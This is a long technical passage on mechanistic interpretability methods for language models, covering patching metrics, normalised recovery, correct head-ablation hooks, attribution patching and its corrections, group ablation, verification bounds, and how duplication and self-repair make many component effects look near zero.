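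Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that GPT-2 small was correct 99.5% of the time on a task that required repeating a four-word sequence, so moderate damage to a head might not show up in the model's accuracy. On simple addition the model was never correct, so no ablation could lower its accuracy further. The average log-probabilities, −0.83 for repetition and −7.44 for addition, left room for change on both tasks.

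The logit difference requires the experimenter to name a wrong answer. When a task has many possible answers, experimenters usually compare average logits instead. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied a model that chose among ten expressions of confidence, such as "highly likely", and measured the logit of the original choice minus the mean logit of the other nine. Comparing sums can be misleading when the groups differ in size. For the task of completing a range of years, Zhang and Nanda used the sum of the logits of all valid years minus the sum for all earlier ones. If the range starts in 1745, there are 54 valid two-digit endings (46 to 99) and 45 earlier ones (00 to 44). Adding 1 to every logit would raise this score by 9, although the predictions and the difference between the two averages would stay the same.

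KL divergence needs no list of answers and registers any change in the predictions, including changes unrelated to the task. In a noising screen, it can't distinguish a component that helps from one that hurts, because both give a positive value. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and relying mainly on the logit difference where the metrics give different results.

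### Normalising the effect

A change of 1.4 in the logit difference is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the clean and corrupted runs were. Experimenters therefore often report a denoising effect as a fraction of that gap:

recovery = [m(patched) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, where the correct answer is "John". If restoring one head raises the corrupted value to −2.1, the head recovers 1.4 / 7 = 0.2 of the gap between the two prompts. For noising, the numerator becomes m(clean) − m(patched), and a value of 1 means that the patch removes the whole gap, which is the convention in *reward-lens*. Both fractions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, restoring a head that works against the correct answer gives a negative recovery.

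The fraction becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. If they are 0.3 and 0.2, a change of 0.2 counts as a recovery of 2, and a few such pairs can dominate an average. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) removes pairs with a small denominator, which left 229 of 256 in one task. It is important to report how many pairs were removed, because the result applies only to the rest. An alternative is to average the numerator and the denominator separately over all pairs and divide once.

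### Catching patches that wreck the output

The logit difference can also mislead, because a damaged model becomes less confident in the wrong answer. In the example above, suppose a patch damages the corrupted run so badly that the model assigns every token the same logit. The logit difference is then 0 and the recovery is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5, so the patch would rank above the head that restored a fifth of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such false positives and advise looking at the two answers separately. A real recovery should substantially raise the probability of "Mary", not just lower that of "John".

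As a safeguard, Thavarasa and Sukumar counted a patch as changing the answer only if the two allowed answers still had a combined probability of at least 0.30. They tested this requirement by replacing the activation with a random vector of the same magnitude, and only about 2% of these patches counted as changing the answer.

The threshold has to suit the task. In IOI, the intact GPT-2 small gives the two names a combined probability of only about 50%, so a fixed threshold of 30% could reject patches that do little harm. Comparing the combined probability with its value in the unpatched run on the same prompt avoids this problem. The check is equally useful for noising and ablation, where breaking the model's output also moves the logit difference towards zero and can make a component look specific to the task.

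### What changed when researchers varied the method

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda ran an early systematic test of how much these choices affect published findings. Some of their clearest evidence concerns two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the score of the correct name. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", the logit difference and the KL divergence both detected the two heads, but probability missed 11.10. The original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head needed an effect below about −0.027 to count as detected, and 11.10 scored −0.022. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and probability detected neither head, though the logit difference could still detect both.

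The metric also changed how concentrated factual knowledge seemed to be at the last token of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored groups of five neighbouring MLP blocks at each subject token. The total effect at the last token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

The corruption method made a similar difference on the task about years. With probability as the metric, replacing the year detected three helpful heads and adding Gaussian noise to it detected seven, but only two heads were detected by both methods. But in a four-layer model that completes documentation for Python functions, heads 3.0 and 3.6 stood out under both corruption methods and all three metrics.

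Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their advice to prefer matched prompts and the logit difference has still held up in later work, which often adds other measures. Thavarasa and Sukumar report normalised recovery and the share of answers that change, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also reports how often the model's first output token changes.

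### Removing the right part of an attention layer

A layer's output projection is the matrix that multiplies the joined outputs of its heads. Each head has its own slice of the vector only before this multiplication, so zeroing a slice of the layer's final output doesn't remove a head.

Take a layer with two heads, whose outputs on some prompt are the single numbers 3 and 1. The rows of the projection matrix are (1, 1) for the first head and (1, −1) for the second. The layer's output is:

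3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (4, 2)

Replacing the 3 with 0 before the multiplication removes the first head and leaves (1, −1). Zeroing the first coordinate after the multiplication is the wrong intervention and gives (0, 2). It removes the first coordinate of both heads' contributions, but the first head still contributes 3 to the second coordinate.

The mistake is easy to make because software libraries let users attach a function, called a hook, to a whole attention layer and edit its output. The code runs without errors and produces a plausible ranking. Huang found the mistake in an existing program, where the wrong and correct hooks gave nearly uncorrelated rankings of the heads. The correct hook edits the input to the output projection. Mean ablation and patching, which replace the head's slice with another value instead of zero, also need this hook.

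An attention head computes its attention weights by comparing query vectors with key vectors, then uses those weights to average value vectors. In GPT-2, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many recent models use grouped key-value heads, where several heads share keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 query heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, one for every four heads. Replacing one slice at the input of the output projection still removes a single head, but if a set of values is replaced, four heads change at once and the measured effect is that of the whole group. The experimenter therefore has to say whether the ranking is of heads or of groups.

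### Choosing the token position

Patching a head at all token positions at once gives one score per head. Patching each position separately shows at which positions the head affects the metric, but for a 14-token prompt, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small then require 2,016 interventions instead of 144. If prompts differ in length, the experimenter should align positions by role, such as "the second name", instead of counting from the start.

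Testing only the last token can miss steps that happen at earlier tokens. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's experiment on Gemma-3-4B, patching at the position of the number changed the answer most often at layers 14 and 15 and had no effect by layer 20. Patching at the last token worked best at layers 21 and 22. The model evidently evaluated the condition at the number and later moved the result to the last token.

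### Checks before a sweep

A few quick tests can catch most of these errors before they affect thousands of runs.

1. Measure the intact model's accuracy on the clean prompts. Thavarasa and Sukumar required at least 85%, and they also discarded any item whose source prompts the model answered incorrectly.
2. Compare the metric on the clean and corrupted prompts. If the gap is small, the pair can't reveal much, and normalised effects will be unstable.
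3. Print a few pairs token by token to confirm that they have the same length and differ only where intended.
4. Patch a component with its own activation from the same run. The output should not change.
5. Restore all heads and MLP blocks at every position in a corrupted run. If the two prompts have the same length and end in the same token, the recovery should be 1, because every term in the final sum then has its clean value.
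6. Inspect the input of the output projection while ablating one head. Huang's automated tests check that the hook changes only that head's slice and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.
7. Record the metric, the log-probability of each answer and their combined probability for a handful of components, including one with a known role if the task has one.

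## Screening large models at an affordable cost

Screening by real ablation takes a separate run for each component and prompt, so screening the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 prompts takes 204,800 runs. Dividing the model into smaller components takes far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues point out in *AtP* (2024) that Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, computes about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one separately would take as many runs.

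An experimenter can reduce the computation by estimating all the effects from gradients, or by ablating many components at a time and working out their separate effects. Either approach gives a provisional ranking, and the experimenter then ablates the top components individually to measure their effects directly.

### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2022 as a fast estimate of activation patching. It uses the gradient of the metric, the rate at which the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, computes the gradients for all activations in a single backward pass.

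Let a be a component's output on the clean prompt and a′ its output on the corrupted one. The true effect of noising is m(a′) − m(a), where m(a) is the metric as a function of that output. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces this function with a straight line that has the same slope at a:

m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · g

Here g is the gradient at a, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Subtracting m(a) from both sides gives:

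estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

For example, if patching moves a head's output by 0.5 in a direction that lowers the logit difference by 2 per unit, the estimated effect is −1.0.

A forward pass on the clean prompt gives a for every component, a forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives a′, and a backward pass from the clean run gives g. Each prompt pair therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the model has, so 200 pairs need 400 forward and 200 backward passes. To estimate mean or zero ablation, the experimenter replaces a′ with the mean or zero. For denoising, the gradient comes from the corrupted run.

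The gradient accounts for every path from the component to the output, including paths through later layers. The estimate therefore approximates the component's total effect and can reveal components whose direct effect is zero.

Kramár and colleagues average the absolute value of the estimate over prompt pairs, because they found that positive and negative effects on different prompts often cancel. This keeps a component that helps on some prompts and hurts on others, but it loses the sign. Storing the signed average as well requires no extra model runs.

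The straight line is a good approximation if patching changes the activation only a little or if the rest of the model responds almost linearly. The method suits heads and neurons better than whole layers, whose outputs change more and which are few enough to ablate directly. Even for small parts, the estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared its estimates for individual connections with the results of real patching and found an R² of 0.27, so the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which could mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects but could also come from noise alone. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and an ordinary least-squares fit between two equally spread sets of scores with that correlation has a slope of 0.52.

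### Saturation and cancellation

Errors that make an important component look unimportant are the most serious, because the experimenter may never test it. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes.

One is saturated attention. A head applies softmax to turn its scores for the earlier positions into attention weights. If only one score changes, the weight on that position follows the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s measures how far the score stands above the others. The curve is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose s is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The weight then falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, more than 40 times too small. In Pythia-12B, many of the components that attribution patching missed were queries or keys whose replacement strongly changed an attention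 weight.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key to get the exact change in the attention weights, then multiplying that change by the gradient with respect to the weights. In the example, this replaces −0.02 with −0.88. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. The fix works only for queries and keys that the experimenter patches directly. If the experimenter patches an earlier head's whole output, the method still uses the linear estimate for that output's effect on attention in later layers.

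The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects, which can turn a small error in one into a large error in their sum. Suppose patching a component changes the metric by 2.0 directly and by −1.8 through a later layer that compensates, for a total of 0.2. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true total.

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. Each pass gives an estimate of the component's effect, and the final score is the sum of the estimates' absolute values divided by the number of layers minus one. If the model in the example has 24 layers, dropping the compensating layer leaves the direct effect of 2.0, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.02 as before. The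 score is (2.0 + 22 × 0.02) / 23 ≈ 0.11, which is still below the true 0.2 but about five times the uncorrected estimate.

Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose estimates GradDrop had improved most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if most of the direct effect was cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

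Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for a single prompt pair. For a larger set of prompts, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt and averaging over many pairs removes much of the problem. Their tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and mostly measured noising. On IOI, AtP\* was noticeably worse at predicting the effects of denoising, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this. An experimenter who screens in both directions should therefore verify more components from the denoising list.

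Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that repairs of this kind miss the main source of error. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for curvature:

second-order term = ½ (a′ − a) · H(a′ − a)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's output. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Most of the error therefore arises later in the network, so a local correction can't remove it.

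Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. A score far below 1 means the estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The ratio is unstable when the estimate is close to zero, so the experimenter should then look at the second-order term itself. Adding the second-order term to the estimate also corrects it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version of this correction that divides the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Each step takes one forward and two backward passes. Actually ablating one component takes a single forward pass and has no approximation error, so it is simpler for a short list of doubtful components.

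### Integrated gradients and relevance patching

Attribution patching also works for the connections between components. The experimenter multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient with respect to the later component's input. This variant, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores all 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, improved it by taking gradients at several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows the averaging from an older technique called integrated gradients:

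score = (a′ − a) · (average of g over n blended inputs)

blended input k = corrupted embeddings + (k/n) × (clean embeddings − corrupted embeddings), for k = 1 to n

Averaging helps with saturation because some blends usually fall where the curve is steep. In the attention example, suppose five blends move s in equal steps from −2 to 6, giving −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6. The average slope is 0.097, so the estimated change is −8 × 0.097 = −0.78, close to the true −0.88. Hanna and colleagues also use five blends.

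The method also allows KL divergence to be used as the metric. In the clean run, the divergence from the model's own predictions is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. Plain attribution patching would therefore give every component a score of zero, but the gradients at the other blends generally aren't zero.

However, a blend of two names' embeddings doesn't correspond to any real word, and it changes all components at once instead of one at a time. Even with many blends, the score may not equal the effect of a real patch.

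Relevance patching, introduced in *RelP* (2025), keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the model's output, dividing it among the components of each earlier layer by fixed rules that preserve the total. The coefficients don't depend only on the local slope, and computing them takes just one backward pass. Li and Subramani found only weak agreement between EAP-IG and relevance patching, so the choice of method affects the ranking.

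The table compares the cost of screening the 1,024 heads of a 32-layer model on 200 prompt pairs.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Real patching of every head | 205,200 (204,800 of them patched) | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 400 | 200 |
| AtP\* | Under 800 | 6,600 |
| EAP-IG with five blends | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Relevance patching | 400 | 200 |

### Ablating components in groups

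Group methods use real ablations and need no gradients, which is useful when the metric is accuracy or the quality of a long answer. In random subset ablation, the experimenter ablates each component with a small probability p in every run, so that a run on a model with 1,024 heads and p = 0.02 ablates about 20 of them. The estimated effect of component c is:

estimate = average change in the metric over runs with c ablated − average change over runs with c intact

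Every run contributes to the estimate for every component. Each run can also use a different prompt, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of prompts.

The method assumes that effects are roughly additive, meaning that ablating a set changes the metric by the sum of the individual effects. If so, the other components contribute equally to both averages and cancel out. Kramár and colleagues worked out the error when pairs of components interact, so that ablating both has an additional effect beyond the sum:

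expected estimate = true effect of c + p × (sum of c's interactions with all other components)

A small p keeps this error small, but each component is ablated in fewer runs, so the estimate of its effect is noisier. Kramár and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.03 after larger values did worse.

Two components that can replace each other, like the inputs of an OR, score zero in a single-component noising screen. By the formula, subset ablation gives each a small but nonzero expected estimate. If ablating both lowers the logit difference by 3, the interaction is −3, so with p = 0.02 each component has an expected estimate of −0.06. Sampling noise can easily hide an effect this small.

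The experimenter can also divide the components into fixed blocks, ablate one block at a time, and test individual components only in the blocks with large effects. With 1,024 heads in blocks of 32, the first stage takes 32 runs per prompt, and each block with a large effect adds another 32. The experimenter can repeat the division at several levels. If only one head matters, splitting into three at each level finds it in about 20 runs. However, opposite effects within a block can cancel. If a name mover head and head 10.7, which works against the correct name, fall into the same block, the block may look unimportant. Kramár and colleagues recommend blocks for a single prompt pair and random subsets for many pairs, because the number of runs needed for blocks grows with the number of prompts.

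### Compressed sensing

Bair and colleagues used random subsets of heads to find those responsible for mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming. Compressed sensing methods recover a long list of numbers from a few combined measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero. If k of N heads matter, the theory suggests that k × log(N/k) measurements can be enough, up to a constant factor.

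For each measurement, they zeroed a random set of heads and recorded the model's accuracy. They made sure that every head was ablated about equally often, then fitted a linear model:

accuracy in run i ≈ baseline + sum of x_j over the heads j ablated in run i

Here x_j is the estimated effect of ablating head j. These effects were fitted with Lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of their absolute values and so sets most of them to zero. The five heads with the most negative estimates were the candidates.

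The experiments covered six instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 512 to 1,920 attention heads. Each GSM8K evaluation measured accuracy on 100 problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the experiments used 100 such evaluations and ablated about 20 heads in each, so every head was ablated only about twice. Ablating the heads one at a time would take 1,024 evaluations.

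The comparison leaves out the computation needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 evaluations with 1%, 2% and 5% of heads ablated, then keeping the combination whose top heads do the most damage when ablated. Running all nine combinations separately would take 1,800 evaluations, more than the full screen. The method saves computation only if the experimenter reuses runs or already knows which settings work.

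Zeroing the five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 37.8%, a loss of 40.6 percentage points, or about 52% of the original accuracy. The loss is an average over three repetitions, with a standard deviation of 6.8. Zeroing five random heads lowered accuracy by an average of 5.99, with a standard deviation of 5.82. Bair and colleagues label this figure "% drop" without defining it. If they mean a share of the original accuracy instead of percentage points, it equals a loss of 4.7 points, which makes little difference to the comparison. Before selecting the five heads, they excluded a few that damaged performance on many tasks.

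The method was more reliable at finding an important group of heads than at reproducing the full ranking. With 100 evaluations, its top five heads included on average a third of the top five from a full single-head screen, and with 300 evaluations they included 53%. Bair and colleagues attribute the low overlap to two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, which together account for most of the damage. The other selected heads matter less, and noise easily changes their order. The method may be adequate for an experimenter who wants only the strongest heads, but it can miss moderately important ones.

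### Verifying the top components

After any of these estimates, the experimenter should sort the components by absolute score and ablate them one at a time, starting from the top. Ablating the top 50 of 1,024 heads on 200 prompts takes 10,000 runs, about 5% of a full sweep. The measured effects then replace the estimates in the ranking. The experimenter should also report the measured effects, because Kramár and colleagues tested how well attribution patching orders components but not how accurately it predicts the size of their effects.

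Verification exposes components that the estimate scored too high, since their real effects turn out to be small, but it misses important ones that scored too low to be tested. If saturation pushes an important head down to rank 700, an experimenter who stops at rank 50 will never ablate it, and nothing in the verified list will show that it is missing.

Kramár and colleagues therefore use random subset ablation to put an upper limit on the effects that remain undetected. The experimenter sets aside the top components and ablates random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, let D be the average change in the metric when it is ablated minus the average change when it is intact. With many runs, the limit at 99% confidence is approximately:

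upper limit = |D| + 2.33 × standard error of D

The largest of these limits applies to all the unverified components. For example, if the component with the highest limit has D = 0.02 and a standard error of 0.03, its limit is 0.09. The experimenter can be 99% confident that no unverified component changes the logit difference by more than 0.09 on its own. This limit is low enough if the weakest candidate of interest has an effect of 0.3. If that effect is 0.05, the experimenter needs to do more runs or verify more components. Four times as many runs roughly halve the standard error.

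In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues set aside the top 1,024 components and calculated limits at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. Calculating these limits for a large set of prompts took far less computation than verifying the 1,024 components on every prompt pair.

The limit depends on the additivity assumption, so strong interactions between components can make it too low. It also applies only to the average effect of ablating one component. A head that responds to a single name can have a large effect on a few prompts but a small average effect. Two heads that can replace each other may both fall below the limit even though the model needs at least one of them.

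A component that passes verification has a real effect for the chosen prompts, metric and replacement value, but is still only a candidate for the circuit. The verified components may also leave out much of the mechanism. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads they had selected for a task and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly.

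## What the many near-zero effects mean

In most screens, a few components have large effects and a long tail of others have effects close to zero. A component can score near zero and still take part in a behaviour, because another component may duplicate it, later components may compensate for its loss, or its effect may be too small, too rare or too variable to show in an average.

### The typical shape

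Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the attention heads of two transformers one at a time. Kadem and Zheng credit them with introducing the method. One of the models translates English into French, and its encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, has six layers of 16 heads. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation.

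Only eight of the encoder's 96 heads changed the score significantly (p < 0.01) when removed one at a time, and removing four of those eight raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 points and the largest gain was 0.24. The second model, BERT, has 144 heads and was tested on judging how the meanings of two sentences relate. Most of its heads also made little difference to accuracy when removed one at a time.

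Larger models show a similar pattern. Kramár and colleagues measured effects in Pythia models of several sizes, treating each head's queries, keys, values and output at each token position as separate components. The logarithmic scale on their plot for attention components in Pythia-410M runs from 1 down to 0.0000001. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the importance of components "extremely heavy-tailed", meaning that a few components account for a very large share of the total.

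With such a wide range, the cutoff for "near zero" is the experimenter's choice. On a linear plot, an effect of 0.01 looks like zero next to an effect of 1, but it is 100,000 times the smallest value in the range.

### What the shape supports

A ranking with many near-zero effects shows that few components cause a large change in this metric, on these prompts, when removed one at a time from an otherwise intact model. Michel and colleagues include the same intact-model condition when they call most heads redundant "given the rest of the model". The ranking doesn't show that few components matter in general, that the model doesn't use the others, or that a small circuit carries out the behaviour, though people tend to draw these conclusions.

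The effect of removing a head depends heavily on which other heads remain. The 96 changes in BLEU from removing one encoder head at a time add up to about +2.6. If the effects were additive, removing every encoder head would raise the score from 36.05 to about 38.6. But when the heads were removed in order of estimated importance, least important first, the score had fallen to around 30 by the time a fifth of them remained.

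Removing heads together from across the whole model had little effect on performance until about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT were gone. Performance then dropped sharply, although 92% of the encoder's heads had made no significant difference when removed individually. The heads were ordered for removal by the average absolute gradient of the loss, which gave better results than ordering them by their measured individual effects. Ranking components by their individual effects is therefore an unreliable way to predict which sets of components a model can do without.

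The second conclusion fails because a component that is idle on one task may be essential to another. The third requires evidence that a screen doesn't provide, since a screen never runs the model with only the top components in place.

### Components that duplicate each other

Two components that supply the same information both score zero if either is enough, like the inputs of the OR gate described earlier.

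A small model from Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows how much single ablations can understate the effect of a group of heads. The model has 51 million parameters and eight layers of 16 heads each. Xu trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, with a retrieval task mixed in at a rate of 10%. Each text in the task gives a word as the secret code and continues with other material, after which the model must recall the word. The table gives the model's accuracy on 2,000 such texts after 4,000 training steps, with heads from the first layer zeroed.

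| Heads zeroed | Accuracy | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | – |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| Heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 together | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Heads 0, 1, 5 and 7 together | 0.847 | −0.004 |

The four single-head losses add up to 0.366, but removing the four heads together costs 0.692, nearly twice as much. (A figure caption in the paper gives accuracies of about 0.96 before and 0.20 after the joint ablation for the same checkpoint, so the exact values are uncertain, but the drop is large either way.)

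A single-head screen would have found head 15 but probably missed head 3, because removing head 3 left the accuracy at 0.831, the same as removing a random set of heads from that layer. Xu found the four heads without ablation, by measuring how many directions each head's output spanned across the 2,000 texts. For these four, the number rose from about 2 to more than 20 while the model was learning the task, which suggests that their output had begun to depend on the codeword. When the model has to give the code, each of the four attends to the codeword's first occurrence 42 to 95 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

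All four heads are in the same layer, so none receives another's output. Removing head 15 leaves the outputs of the other three unchanged, so the extra loss must arise later, where the model uses their combined output. The heads may carry copies of the same information. Another possible explanation is that accuracy has a threshold. Suppose the correct codeword leads its nearest rival by 4 logits and each head contributes 1.5 to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2.5 and the answer stays correct, while removing all four gives −2 and the answer changes. Every single-head loss in this example is zero even though the contributions are additive. Repeating the ablations with the logit difference as the metric would help separate the two explanations.

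The joint result also doesn't prove that head 3 matters, because the other three heads might account for the whole drop. To test head 3, the experimenter would ablate heads 6, 14 and 15 and compare accuracy with and without head 3.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Unlike duplication, which is present before any ablation, self-repair is a response to the ablation. Wang and colleagues first saw it in their indirect object work. When they ablated the name mover heads, other heads, generally in later layers, began to copy the name. They called these backup name mover heads. As a result of self-repair, the name movers' scores understate their normal contribution. The backups score near zero because they do little of the copying on these prompts while the name movers are working.

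McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in whole attention layers and named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew lost heads. They ran their 7-billion-parameter model on a factual prompt and calculated each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the most likely next token. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 alternatives to average out noise, and recalculated all the contributions. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers barely changed.

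Many late MLP blocks also responded to the ablation, pushing the top token's logit down less than they did in the intact model. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce such backups. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the later layer replaces only the lost contribution to the logit or also other information that the ablated layer supplied.

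### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair with an accounting identity. If nothing downstream responds to an ablation, the correct token's logit should change by exactly as much as the head's direct effect. Any difference between the two is self-repair:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit and its replacement adds nothing, so its direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is the observed change minus the change in direct effect, or −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table shows other possible outcomes for the same head.

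| Change in logit | Self-repair | What happened downstream |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | 60% of the loss made up |
| 0 | 0.5 | The whole loss made up |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | More than the loss made up |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components did worse without the head |

A screen by total effect sees only the first column, so it would score the head in the third row at zero.

Rushing and Nanda applied the identity to individual heads in several model families. In Pythia-1B, they resample-ablated every head on a million tokens of the model's training data. Many later-layer heads showed self-repair, but it was partial on average, and ablating them still produced a small but noticeable drop in the logit.

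In Pythia-410M, the amount of repair also varied enormously from one token to the next for two heads with clear repair on average. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others the model did better without the head. Head 20.14 has a sizeable direct effect, but that effect on a token showed no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. An experimenter therefore can't correct a screen by assuming that, say, 70% of every loss gets repaired.

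### Why self-repair happens

Part of it comes from the rescaling of the final vector, which the model divides by a factor S proportional to the vector's length. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the sum, removing it shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution counts for more. With S′ for the factor after the ablation:

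change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 above the average for the vocabulary, the head's direct effect changes by −0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in length offsets more than half of the loss, even though no later head or MLP block responded.

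Roughly the same formula applies to the logit difference. If a head's direct effect on the logit difference is 0.5 and the intact model's logit difference is 3.56, as in IOI, the first term is only 0.07. Rescaling should therefore hide less of a head's effect when the screen uses the logit difference than when it uses the correct logit alone.

The type of ablation matters too. Rushing and Nanda looked at one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The scaling factor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models and layers, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this average as a rough indication, because some percentages were so extreme that they limited each one to between 0 and 100 before averaging.

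A second cause is that ablating a component can also remove a later component's opposition to it. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the early component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The accounting identity then gives a self-repair of 0.7, even though no other component has compensated for the ablation. The total effect correctly measures the early component's net contribution of 0.3.

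Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often account for much of this response. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most responsive neuron in the final layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

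Their third explanation is more speculative. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the running vector holds a guess at the answer, which each layer refines. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it may also change the vector to mark the job as done. If that head is ablated, the vector still marks the job as needed, so a later head does it. In support of this, they found that the backup heads in IOI started to copy names when given the vector that the name movers normally receive. Against it, they observed informally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired.

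### How much self-repair distorts a ranking

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair may not hinder the search for circuits much, because the most important components have far larger effects than the others. If repair removed 60% of every effect, a head with a direct effect of 2.0 would still score 0.8 and remain near the top. A head with a direct effect of 0.2 would score 0.08 and might fall below a cut-off such as 0.1.

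They add that repair may be complete on some narrow sets of prompts. Screens usually run on such sets, so the argument is less reassuring for them. It holds up best for the strongest components and gives little assurance that a screen will detect moderately important ones.

### Effects that an average hides

A near-zero average can conceal large effects on individual prompts. Kramár and colleagues measure how much positive and negative effects offset each other with a cancellation ratio:

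cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects over prompts| / (sum of absolute effects over prompts)

The cancellation ratio is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For example, if ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 1.0 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.8 on the other half, the average effect is −0.1 and the average absolute effect is 0.9, so the ratio is 1 − 0.1/0.9 = 0.89.

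Averaging also hides rare effects. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that each responded to only one name. Their IOI set used six names in 120 prompt pairs, with each name as the correct answer in 20. If ablating a component lowers the logit difference by 3 when the answer is "Jessica" and has no effect otherwise, its average effect is −0.5. With 100 names, the average would be −0.03, and the component would probably go unnoticed.

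Some components have a role that the prompts never require. Rushing and Nanda found that a head's direct effect tends to be significant on only a small share of tokens. The backup name movers, for example, copy names in some ordinary text but do little copying in IOI.

Xu's model shows why experimenters shouldn't call such components unused. Removing the four retrieval heads raised the model's average prediction error on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82. Removing all 16 heads in that layer raised it to 3.96, but lowered retrieval accuracy only a little further, from 0.151 to 0.129. The other 12 heads evidently matter a lot for predicting stories, although a screen on retrieval could rank most of them near the bottom.

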